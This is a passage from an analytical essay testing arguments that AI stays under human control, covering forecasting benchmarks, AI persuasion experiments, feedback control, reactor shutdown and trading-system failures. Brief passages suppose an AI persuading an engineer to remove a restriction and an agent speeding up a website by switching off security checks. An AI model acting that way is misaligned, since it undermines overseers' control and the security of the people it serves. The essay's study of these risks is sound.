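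The AI Futures Project also denies that there is a single "human level", since people with more talent or better tools keep passing the previous best. Narayanan and Kapoor would agree that tools keep raising the limit of what people can do. The two sides disagree about whether AI can pass that limit without people, and the chess programs show that it sometimes can.

### What people permit

Narayanan and Kapoor's best answer to the symmetry objection is the distinction between capability and power. An agent can hire an architect only if someone has given it money, an account and permission to make contracts. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they say an organisation would want to see a system work reliably in minor matters before trusting it with important ones. They imagine a robot sent to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally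 and ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they let it run anything important.

This is a better argument than P2. It doesn't require people to be as capable as AI, but it does require them to be careful about what they permit. The AI Futures Project doubts they will be, because it expects the least cautious users to set the pace. It cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their hospitals having made any decision about it. A doctor can ask the model for a second opinion without giving it authority over patients. But if the doctor accepts whatever it suggests, the model in effect has the doctor's authority, and no hospital has tested whether it should have it.

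The AI Futures Project also questions whether restrictions would hold against a system much more capable than people. It accepts that they are useful while AI is near the human level and could buy time to find something better. For more capable systems, it compares restrictions to ordinary computer security, which stops most criminals but not Mossad, Israel's intelligence service. Besides using passwords, spy agencies try to make sure that their staff are loyal, which is the counterpart of alignment. The comparison assumes an AI system that is hostile and as resourceful as a state. Narayanan and Kapoor want to stop any system from acquiring such resources in the first place, so the two sides are partly arguing about different stages of the same process.

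In experiments where AI was the stronger partner, giving a person the final say lowered the average score by about half a standard deviation. A company that noticed this would be tempted to take the person out of the decision, or to tell them to agree with the AI unless something was obviously wrong. Having people defer would bring the score back up to what the AI achieves alone, and so make P2 true, but people who always defer have no real authority over the decision.

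## Forecasting and persuasion as tests of the human ceiling

Deferring to an AI system improves a decision only if the system is better at the task than the person. According to P5, chance keeps AI from being much better at many tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor used this premise in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute to predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, "particularly teams of humans and especially if augmented with simple automated tools". They made the same prediction about "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

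Under these conditions, persuasion, for example, counts as a test only if it gets people to do something that is bad for them. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the predictions are still imprecise, because they don't know how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses, such as limited patience in persuasion and poor calibration in forecasting. A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time.

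### Irreducible error and the Brier score

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score,

(f − o)²

where f is the probability they gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 50 per cent every time always scores 0.25.

Suppose an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening. A forecaster who says 70 per cent scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so the expected score is

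0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21

A forecaster who says 60 per cent can expect

0.7 × 0.16 + 0.3 × 0.36 = 0.22

No forecast has an expected score below 0.21. For any event with probability p, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

where the first term is the irreducible error and the second comes from the forecaster's own mistake. Being wrong by ten percentage points adds only 0.01, which luck can easily hide unless there are a great many questions.

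But the 70 per cent depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose governments of a certain kind survive 70 per cent of confidence votes. A journalist who has talked to the wavering members can tell apart two equally common situations, one where the government survives 90 per cent of the time and one where it survives 50 per cent. The journalist's best expected score is the average of 0.09 and 0.25, or 0.17. Someone who knew how every member would vote could get close to zero.

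The floor therefore depends on both the event and the available information. If an AI system can find or read things that people miss, its floor is lower than theirs. Chaos sets a firmer limit in some fields. Weather forecasts become random about 15 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). Nobody knows the corresponding limit for elections or wars.

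### AI against professional forecasters

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs the comparison that best fits the first prediction. It sets a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots, which cannot see the professionals' forecasts. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' probabilities.

Metaculus scores the teams by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. On a yes-or-no question, a team that gave 57 per cent to the correct answer scores about 20 points less than a team that gave it 70 per cent. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the scores so far.

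| Season | Bots' average score against Pros | Clear win for Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the summer one about 93 per cent of the time. Individually, four of the ten Pros still beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

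The spring teams had 99 questions in common. Metaculus found that the Pros did better on 64 per cent of them, but that the bots tended to win by larger margins. The bots were behind on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions and ahead on questions with numerical answers, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Only 21 questions were of the main numerical type and only nine were multiple-choice, so these differences may not hold over a larger set. The questions covered business, technology and sport as well as geopolitics.

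A second test, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. The best system, from Cassi AI, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several models. ForecastBench generates some of its questions automatically from sources such as economic statistics, and 17 AI entries were ahead of the superforecasters in an early ranking on these. It takes other questions from prediction platforms, including markets where people bet on events. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on those too, which no AI had done before.

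But the superforecasters last made forecasts for ForecastBench in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on later questions. It acknowledges that the estimate gets less reliable with time, and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems which keep improving are being compared with human forecasts from 2024. Good Judgment has a financial interest in the comparison because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is sound.

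Another weakness of the market questions is that forecasters are given the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, looked at all 527 forecasters on ForecastBench in August and found that 442 had done worse than the price and none had reliably beaten it. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. A program that only copied the price would therefore have ranked near the top, so a high rank on these questions is weak evidence of independent judgement.

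On 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The Cup is a seasonal forecasting contest open to people and bots. Hindustan Times reports that other AI systems came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang had built the winner in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. People had taken the first two places in the previous Cup. In July forecasters on Metaculus had put the chance of a bot winning the summer Cup at 15 per cent, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

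The Cup is a looser test than the team matches. Its human entrants are not necessarily the world's best, and it covers only about four months. Entrants also earn more points the longer they stay close to the right answer, which favours a program that can update its forecasts day and night. Narayanan and Kapoor might call that an advantage in patience rather than insight. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches.

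The first prediction, as worded, still holds. In the comparison that best matches its terms, a team of trained people performs about as well as a team of the best bots, and no published result shows AI meaningfully ahead of such a team on geopolitics. However, human forecasters now often use AI for research, so their scores may overstate what people could do with only simple tools.

Even when AI forecasts are only as accurate as human ones, they are much cheaper and faster. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, whereas the company FutureSearch charges a few dollars for an AI forecast that takes ten minutes. A government could get AI forecasts on thousands of possible crises for the price of human forecasts on ten.

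### How much room is left

P5 predicts parity if people are already near the limit, but parity would also appear briefly if AI were on its way past them. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, regards forecasting as a good test case for this reason. In July he expected to have a fair idea within a year of whether AI would level off near the best people, and a decisive answer within two.

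Daniel Reeves expects AI's forecasting accuracy to level off. He thinks AI may become slightly better than people, but not much better, at least over the next couple of years. He co-wrote a 2010 study of American football, baseball and film revenues, which found that prediction markets were only slightly more accurate than polls or very simple statistical models. In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, he compares most forecasting to predicting next month's weather. A game between two top teams is roughly a coin toss, and studying the players' social media adds very little.

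Alexander puts the odds of AI far surpassing people at about 70 to 30. He argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that sports leagues deliberately make games hard to predict, for instance by capping salaries to keep teams evenly matched. In the football data, moving from the simple model to the market helped half as much as knowing which teams were playing and how good they were. World events also seem easier to predict than games. The sports markets beat a constant guess of 50 per cent by 0.04 Brier points, while Metaculus's professionals beat it by 0.13.

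Those figures imply Brier scores of about 0.21 for the sports markets and 0.12 for the professionals. A score of 0.12 is about the best possible on events with an 86 per cent chance. Even someone who knew every outcome in advance could improve on the professionals by only 0.12, slightly less than the professionals have already gained over guessing.

Alexander uses three past advances as "anchors" to estimate how much of that AI might gain. For each, he asks what probability an AI with the same advantage would give to an event that the market puts at 50 per cent and that later happens. The first is the advantage of markets over simple models in Reeves's study, which gives an average forecast of 54 per cent. The second is the lead of Samotsvety, an unusually successful forecasting team, over ordinary professionals, which gives 56 per cent. The third comes from chess, where the best programs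 can now beat the best people even with a handicap of more than two pawns, and gives 62 per cent.

These gains are larger than they look. A well-calibrated AI could average 54 per cent on events that happen by assigning 64 per cent to half the questions and 36 per cent to the other half. It would then have assigned 64 per cent to 64 of every 100 events that happened and 36 per cent to the other 36, for an average of about 54 per cent. The other rows below are calculated the same way.

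| Anchor | Average forecast when the event happens | Forecasts that would produce it | Brier score (market: 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markets over simple models | 54% | 64% or 36% | 0.23 |
| Samotsvety over ordinary professionals | 56% | 67% or 33% | 0.22 |
| Chess programs over people | 62% | 74% or 26% | 0.19 |

Any of these would surely count as meaningfully outperforming people. But the anchors are guesses about the size of the next advance, which need not match an earlier one. The Samotsvety figure relies on a track record that the team published to advertise itself. Chess is a poor guide because it involves no chance. The gap between people and programs in chess shows how far people fall short of perfect play, but not how much error would remain in a field where luck matters. Alexander calls his calculations napkin maths, some of it done with help from AI.

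Reeves's evidence also has a gap, because he compared methods that drew on much the same public information. Two such methods can score alike because both are close to the floor or because both lack the same facts. AI systems can sometimes gather more facts. De Neufville says Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from documents published by Ethiopia's election board, and that AI can do a week of his research in half an hour.

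Betting results also suggest that market prices leave some room for better forecasts. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. This is an extreme case selected from a great many traders. He told Alexander that he could not repeat it because his AI had already taken the easy money.

Forecasts about AI itself give another reason to doubt that people are at the limit. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) says that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer they gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, during 2026. Chance alone would not produce errors that keep falling on the same side, and forecasters could have reduced them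 by raising their estimates. But all these forecasts concern one connected trend, so the errors may amount to a single large mistake.

About a year before Alexander's article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Policymakers usually need answers to such questions. No AI forecaster has existed long enough for anyone to check its predictions over several years.

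Reeves agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about forecasting but thinks we can learn little about AI in general from it. He compares it to Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill. AI will never be better than people at Candy Land, but nobody would find that reassuring. This is a fair objection to using the first prediction as a test of their whole view. Even if AI levels off at forecasting, P5 would still need separate evidence for every other task it covers.

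### Persuasion by text

Persuasion is one of those tasks, and there the human ceiling looks much less likely to hold. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations, in which people and AI systems tried to persuade 6,923 participants. In the first three experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

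The human persuaders had strong reasons to try hard, since the best in most groups won up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues themselves and had about eight paid hours to research them. Many later returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

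| Human persuaders | Number | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a tournament of 1,154 | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The improvement after coaching was small enough to be due to chance. The researchers also estimated each persuader's effect separately in the first two experiments. The best persuader, a coached debater, had an effect 4 points smaller than AI's.

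People matched the AI only when the researchers limited both the speed and the length of its replies. Normally it answered in less than a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the AI had to wait about 92 seconds and write about 55 words, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. The researchers imposed both limits together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one mattered.

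They think AI leads mainly because it can fit in more information. The limits cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, differences in the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the differences in persuasiveness. This is a correlation, since nobody varied the number of claims separately. If this explanation is right, it counts against P3 as well as P5, because conversation is a common activity and the AI won by writing quickly.

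The human persuaders in the experiments lacked some of the advantages the prediction allows. Each worked alone and could neither paste text nor type while waiting for a reply. The ban on pasting kept out AI-written text, but it also ruled out even a tool as simple as a file of prepared paragraphs. A team with such a file might have closed part of the gap. The persuaders were also strangers to the participants, and a friend or a doctor might do better with the same words.

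When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. Participants were paid, and their conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, conditions a political campaign would find hard to reproduce. A campaign could try to talk to the same people repeatedly, but nobody yet knows whether the effects would add up.

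### Acting against self-interest

In the fourth experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising company that had previously raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to that charity. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. When participants got a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither the canvassers nor the AI had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

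Narayanan and Kapoor had already criticised a similar test, which measured whether a language model could get people to give up a £20 bonus to charity. They objected that people often donate willingly. That objection applies even more strongly to £1, because donors may care more about the charity than about the pound they lose. If losing money were enough to show persuasion against self-interest, every successful sales pitch would count. The £1 experiment does show that AI can change what people do as well as what they say they think.

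A direct test would have to get people to do something they would regret, which ethics committees are unlikely to allow if the harm is real. Fred Heiding and colleagues came closer in 2024 by sending 101 volunteers phishing emails, which try to trick people into opening a harmful link, but with harmless links. Emails that AI researched and wrote without human help got 54 per cent of recipients to click, the same as emails by human experts, though the models were about two years older than the best ones now.

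The second prediction therefore remains untested as worded. Without the self-interest condition, it would already be false for text conversations with strangers, at least when people have to type every reply themselves. P5 also explains persuasion poorly, since slow typing, rather than chance, was the main reason the debaters fell short.

The self-interest condition also excludes less than it seems to. Someone who clicks a phishing link harms themselves without deciding to, because they think the link is safe. Similarly, an AI system could get a restriction removed without persuading an engineer to act against the company's interests. It could convince the engineer that the restriction was unnecessary, and the engineer would remove it in good faith.

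Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were about as closely linked to persuasion as accurate ones. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether participants thought their partner had lied. However, the participants were discussing public policy with little at stake, and an engineer could check a system's claims against its code and records before agreeing to anything.

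## How people control processes faster than themselves

The persuasion experiments suggest that speed matters in more tasks than P3 allows. Even so, Narayanan and Kapoor can still rely on P4, the premise that people build narrow automatic tools for the fast part of a task and keep control of the whole. Engineers have done this since the age of steam, so we can test the premise against a long record.

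People can control a process by correcting it as it runs, as a driver does when the car drifts, or by limiting it in advance, as an engineer does by fitting a device that caps an engine's speed. Correction is only as fast as the person who has to notice the error, decide and act. A limit works with nobody present, but someone has to know beforehand what to forbid. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend two common kinds of limit: fail-safes, which put a system into a safe state when it malfunctions, and circuit breakers, which stop it when it crosses a set threshold.

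### Delay and correction

Correction can go wrong when its effect is delayed, as in a shower with a long pipe. The water is cold, so the bather keeps turning the tap towards hot because nothing happens. Ten seconds later the water is scalding, and the bather turns the tap too far towards cold. Engineers call this kind of correction feedback. *Feedback Fundamentals* (Åström, 2020) lists reducing disturbances among feedback's good properties and causing instability among its bad ones.

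In a simple feedback loop, the controller changes its setting at a speed proportional to the error. Against a slow disturbance, the corrections have time to build up. Against a fast one, the error reverses before they amount to much. The crossover frequency, ω_c, is the frequency at which the correction is exactly as large as the error. If the loop contains a delay T, it is stable only if

ω_c × T < π/2

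with ω_c in radians per second, where a full cycle is 2π radians. The reason is timing. A correction that arrives half a cycle late pushes the same way as the error and makes it worse. Corrections in this loop already lag by a quarter of a cycle, because they take time to build up, so the delay can use up at most another quarter. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare express the general rule in terms of the phase margin, which is the extra lag a loop can tolerate. A delay reduces it by ω_c × T, and here it starts at π/2.

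A cycle at the crossover frequency lasts 2π/ω_c seconds, so the condition requires it to last longer than 4T. Feedback cannot counter disturbances with shorter periods. Someone who responds after 0.25 seconds can at best correct swings that take a second or more, and a manager who sees each day's figures a day late can at best correct swings of four days or more. The practical limits are longer, because a loop tuned to this limit would oscillate forever.

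In the 1950s and 1960s, the engineer Duane McRuer and his colleagues measured trained pilots' performance at this. Jackson's *Measuring Human Performance with a Parameter Tracking Version of the Crossover Model* describes McRuer's model of the pilot and machine together as a gain, an integration and a pure time delay, which is the simple loop above. Pilots adapted to each machine so that pilot and machine together behaved in much the same way, with a crossover frequency of very roughly 3 to 5 radians a second. That is a cycle of about 1.3 to 2 seconds, a little slower than the one-second limit for a quarter-second delay. Adapting to a difficult machine took effort and left pilots with less spare capacity for anything unexpected.

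Delay matters less when people can see what is coming. A driver starts to turn before the car reaches a bend, so the size of the bend matters more than the driver's reaction time. Delay is a bigger problem when the process runs away by itself. *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants* (Middleton and Miller, 2007) shows that the delay a standard type of controller can tolerate in such cases can have an upper limit, however well engineers design the controller. A person can balance a broom on one palm but not a pencil, because the pencil falls too far before the hand can respond.

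### Nested loops

A person can direct something that moves too fast to correct by hand, usually by putting a fast automatic control loop inside a slower one that the person runs. With cruise control, the driver chooses a speed and changes it every few minutes to suit the speed limit and the traffic. In the inner loop, a small computer measures the actual speed and adjusts the engine many times a second to compensate for hills and gusts of wind.

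This works best when the machine's inner loop is several times faster than the person's outer one, so that the person can treat the machine as simply doing what they set. NASA's X-29, an experimental aircraft of the 1980s, was so unstable that an uncorrected error in its nose angle would have doubled before a pilot could react. Computers corrected the angle 40 times a second, and the pilot flew the plane with an ordinary stick.

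A person who leaves fast corrections to an automatic inner loop becomes less aware of the process. A driver using cruise control feels less of what the engine is doing, and may not notice that it is straining until the controller has no more power to add. The inner loop also depends on accurate measurements. If the speed sensor reads 10 kilometres an hour too low, the car will travel 10 kilometres an hour too fast, and the controller will detect no error.

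### Shutting down a nuclear reactor

Narayanan and Kapoor's example of P4 is nuclear reactor control, which they describe as one of the few real tasks that require superhuman speed. This is only partly true. In a nuclear chain reaction, each atom that splits releases neutrons that split others, and each generation of splits takes about a ten-thousandth of a second in a typical water-cooled reactor. If every generation were 0.1 per cent larger than the last, the power would grow about 22,000-fold in one second (1.001 multiplied by itself 10,000 times). Nobody could control that by hand, and it would be difficult even with machinery.

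Reactors are controllable because about 0.65 per cent of the neutrons emerge late, by an average of around 13 seconds. As long as the reaction needs those late neutrons to keep growing, it grows slowly, and with the same 0.1 per cent surplus the power takes roughly half a minute to double. Most reactors also have a natural inner feedback loop, because the reaction weakens as the fuel heats up. Operators can therefore set the power slowly while this feedback and automatic controls hold it steady.

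Emergency shutdown is the part of reactor control that needs speed. In a pressurised-water reactor, the most common kind, the protection system shuts the reactor down if the neutron count or pressure gets too high, if the pressure or flow of cooling water gets too low, or if any of several other measurements leaves its permitted range. Each important quantity typically has three or four separate sensors, and two must agree before the system acts, so one broken sensor can neither cause a shutdown nor prevent one. To shut the reactor down, the system cuts the electric current that holds up the control rods, which absorb neutrons. The rods then fall into the core under their own weight in two or three seconds. A power cut also releases the rods, an example of fail-safe design.

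Under a rule common in Europe, including Germany and Britain, designers have to show that the plant would stay safe for about 30 minutes after an accident begins even if the operators did nothing. That is thousands of times longer than it takes to press a button, because the operators need time to work out what has happened.

In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, operators with wrong information overrode an automatic safety system that was working. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds of the first fault, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. Emergency pumps started automatically about two minutes later. The operators then reduced the flow because a misleading gauge reading made them think there was too much water. A light on the panel seemed to show that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the control system had sent the command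 to close it. More than two hours passed before anyone stopped the leak, and about half the core melted.

A shut-down reactor is also safe only while it stays cool. Its fuel still produces heat, at about 6 or 7 per cent of full power at first and about 1 per cent some hours later. At Fukushima in Japan in 2011, the running reactors shut down as designed when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then knocked out the power for cooling, and three cores melted over the following days. At Chernobyl in 1986, the shutdown itself was dangerous because the control rods had graphite tips that briefly strengthened the reaction as they entered, and the rods took about 18 seconds to go in fully. Soviet engineers later modified the rods and sped up their insertion in the remaining reactors of that type.

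Reactor shutdown is nonetheless good evidence for P4. Operators around the world have relied on it for decades, the measurements and limits are well understood, and the worst accidents involved either an unusual reactor design or events after the control rods were inserted.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

Stock markets are a harder test, because many firms run fast programs that react to each other and no single firm designed the whole system. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell and recovered within about half an hour. Staff of two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, took almost five months to reconstruct what had happened in their *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

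The trouble started in the E-Mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large companies. A mutual fund wanted to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The report does not name the fund, but *Flash Crash report released* (2010), a blog post that reprints the report's summary, quotes a New York Times article in which officials identified it as Waddell & Reed Financial. The fund used a program that sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

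| Time in New York | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The fund's program starts to sell. Prices are already down on worries about European debt. |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-Mini falls about 3 per cent. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, start selling the contracts they had bought. |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | These traders pass over 27,000 contracts back and forth but add only about 200 to their holdings. The price falls another 1.7 per cent. |
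| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software stops E-Mini trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price steadies, then rises. |
| 2:51 | The fund's program finishes selling, into a rising market. |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices. |

The program relied on volume as a sign that there were plenty of buyers, which was a mistake. When the high-frequency traders sold contracts to one another, volume rose, so the program sold faster and gave them more to sell, a feedback loop that amplified the error. It sold 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes. In an earlier sale at least as large, the same fund took account of price and time, did some of the trading manually, and needed more than five hours to sell the first 75,000.

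*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, found that high-frequency traders behaved during the fall much as they had on the previous three days. The trouble was that they and the slower intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts, a small fraction of what the fund was selling. The market crashed even though each program stayed within its own limits.

How much blame the fund deserves is still disputed. Kirilenko and colleagues mention one analysis that found its program never placed orders that forced an immediate sale, and another that found half of its orders did. In April 2015, nearly five years after the crash, American prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with fraud and market manipulation. He later pleaded guilty to placing orders he did not intend to carry out.

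The five-second pause is the best evidence for P4 in this episode. The exchange had set it up in advance to activate when a chain of automatic sell orders threatened to move the price by more than 6 index points, so nobody there had to know what had caused the fall. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The market then reopened with an auction. Five seconds is barely long enough for a person to understand what is on the screen, so much of the new buying probably came from other programs.

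Individual shares had no such common pause. Many trading firms had their own automatic stops, which gave staff time to check whether the prices were real. These stops protected each firm but took buyers out of the market just when sellers needed them. Some firms went back to manual trading and could follow only a few shares, because volume had risen nearly tenfold. Sell orders then matched "stub quotes", absurd prices such as a penny that firms post only because they must quote something. The CFTC and SEC counted over 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes earlier, and the exchanges agreed to cancel them that evening.

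### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a stockbroker that handled about 10 per cent of all trading in American shares, lost control of its computer program. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong.

Knight had written new code for the system that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The code reused a switch that had once turned on Power Peg, a function the firm had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005 Knight had also moved the counter that signaled to Power Peg when an order was complete, without retesting the function. In late July a technician copied the new code to seven of eight servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work.

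At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending staff e-mails that mentioned Power Peg. It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30, but the firm had not designed these messages as alarms and nobody acted on them. When trading started, the eighth server kept sending orders without detecting that the customers already had their shares. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades.

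At the opening, senior staff saw a very large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen didn't display the limit and couldn't stop the orders. Engineers tried to find the fault while the system kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which activated Power Peg on those as well. By the end, Knight had bought $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million.

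Knight built up $6.65 billion of positions in 2,700 seconds, or about $2.5 million a second. At that average rate, the account would have passed its $2 million limit in less than a second, too fast for even an engineer with a correct diagnosis to prevent it. An automatic block at $2 million would have stopped the trading almost at once, as would a program that compared the shares going out with the shares customers had ordered, and neither would have required any information about Power Peg.

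The law already required such limits. In November 2010 the SEC had adopted a rule requiring brokers to have controls that block orders that exceed set financial limits or are plainly wrong. Knight reviewed its systems in 2011 and concluded that it complied. Later that year it lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk used test data by mistake, and it fixed that problem without looking for similar ones elsewhere. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million in the first case under the rule. By then outside investors had rescued Knight, and it had merged with a competitor.

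### Halts and limits since 2010

Narayanan and Kapoor cite the 2010 crash as an example of regulation catching up, because it led to circuit breakers. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes the first, a rule approved in June, within weeks of the crash. It required all American exchanges to stop trading a share for five minutes if its price moved by 10 per cent in five minutes. The rule addressed the problem of firms stopping trading separately.

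From 2013 regulators replaced it with price bands. Exchanges may not trade a share outside a band around its recent average price, and they pause trading for five minutes if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds. Regulators also tightened the rule for halting the whole market. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7 per cent in a day, stops again at 13 per cent, and ends for the day at 20 per cent. The older rule required a 10 per cent fall in the Dow Jones index, so it did not halt trading in 2010.

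The record since then is mixed. On 24 August 2015 the price bands caused 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds. Many funds traded far below the value of the shares they held, partly because traders could not work out what a fund was worth while those shares were not trading. Encyclopedia.pub describes the post-2010 rules as inadequate that day. In March 2020, when the pandemic sent prices down, the market-wide halt took effect on four days. Each time, trading resumed in an orderly way and the market did not reach the next threshold, although prices might have steadied without the halt.

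Halts can also cause the selling they are supposed to prevent. In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide halt. Trading would stop for 15 minutes if the market fell 5 per cent, and for the rest of the day if it fell 7 per cent. The two thresholds were so close that traders hurried to sell before the market shut. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, once after less than half an hour, and the regulator suspended the rule.

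Some fast markets had no comparable protection. On 15 October 2014 the price of American government bonds jumped and fell back within minutes. The *Flash Crash* researchers wrote for LSE that this revived doubts about whether the 2010 crash was an isolated event. The bands also depend on correct data. In June 2024 a fault in the system that publishes them caused trading in dozens of shares to pause, and Berkshire Hathaway, whose main shares cost over $600,000 each, briefly appeared to have lost 99 per cent of its value. The exchange cancelled those trades.

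Limits on orders before they reach the market have a similar record. In May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but mistakenly entered an order for $444 billion. According to the British regulators who later fined the bank, its automatic controls blocked $255 billion of the order. The rest went to a trading program, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. The bank's system had displayed warnings, but the trader could dismiss them. The hard block and the cancellation kept the error from being far worse, but a hard limit closer to the size of the trader's usual orders would have stopped it entirely.

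### When P4 holds

These cases suggest what people need to control a process they cannot follow. They will be too slow to respond as it runs, so they have to write the response beforehand, which they can do only if the machine's task is narrow enough for them to foresee what it might do. They also have to know which readings are acceptable and be able to take them in time. The response has to lead to a state that is safe whatever caused the problem, since nobody will have diagnosed it yet. The first design nearly always misses something, so failures have to be small enough and far enough apart for people to improve it.

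| Condition | Reactor shutdown | E-Mini, 2010 | Individual shares, 2010 | Knight Capital, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow task | Yes | For each program, but not for all of them together | For each program, but not for all of them together | Yes |
| Known bounds | Yes | Yes, in the exchange's software | Only inside each firm | Yes, but not connected to the orders |
| Measurable state | Mostly, though not at Three Mile Island | Price yes, number of willing buyers poorly | Poorly, since firms doubted their own data | Yes |
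| Safe state to stop in | Yes, as long as cooling continues | Yes, a pause for everyone | No, stopping removed buyers | Yes, disconnecting from the market |
| Time to redesign | Yes | Yes | Yes | For regulators, but not for the firm |

Narayanan and Kapoor chose a favourable example, because reactors meet the conditions best. Knight also met most of them, which makes its failure a bigger problem for P4 than the 2010 crash. The firm had a narrow program, a limit, the data to enforce that limit and a safe way to stop, and the law required the firm to use them. According to P4, people are good at building such tools. Knight's managers could have built one in 2011, but they believed they had already done so.

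Having time to redesign a machine also depends on people being willing to stop using it while they work on it. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed after its software responded to a faulty sensor by pushing the nose down. Airlines kept flying the model while Boeing worked on a fix. In March 2019 a second one crashed for much the same reason, bringing the death toll to 346. Regulators around the world then grounded the model, and it stayed out of service in the United States for about 20 months.

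## Supervising AI agents that work faster than people

Engineers can write limits for reactors and trading programs because each machine does one job, and they know roughly what a failure would look like. People give AI agents much looser instructions. If someone asks an agent to find out why a website is slow and fix it, the agent may read logs, change settings, install software or rewrite part of the program. The person may not know which of these actions they would have accepted until they see the result.

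A company can keep an agent away from the payroll, cap its spending and disconnect it at any moment, and these limits work however fast the agent is. They restrict the damage it can do but don't show whether its work is any good. For example, an agent could speed up the website by switching off the site's security checks and still stay within these limits. Somebody has to look at the change and understand it, which takes human time.

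### How many agents one person can supervise

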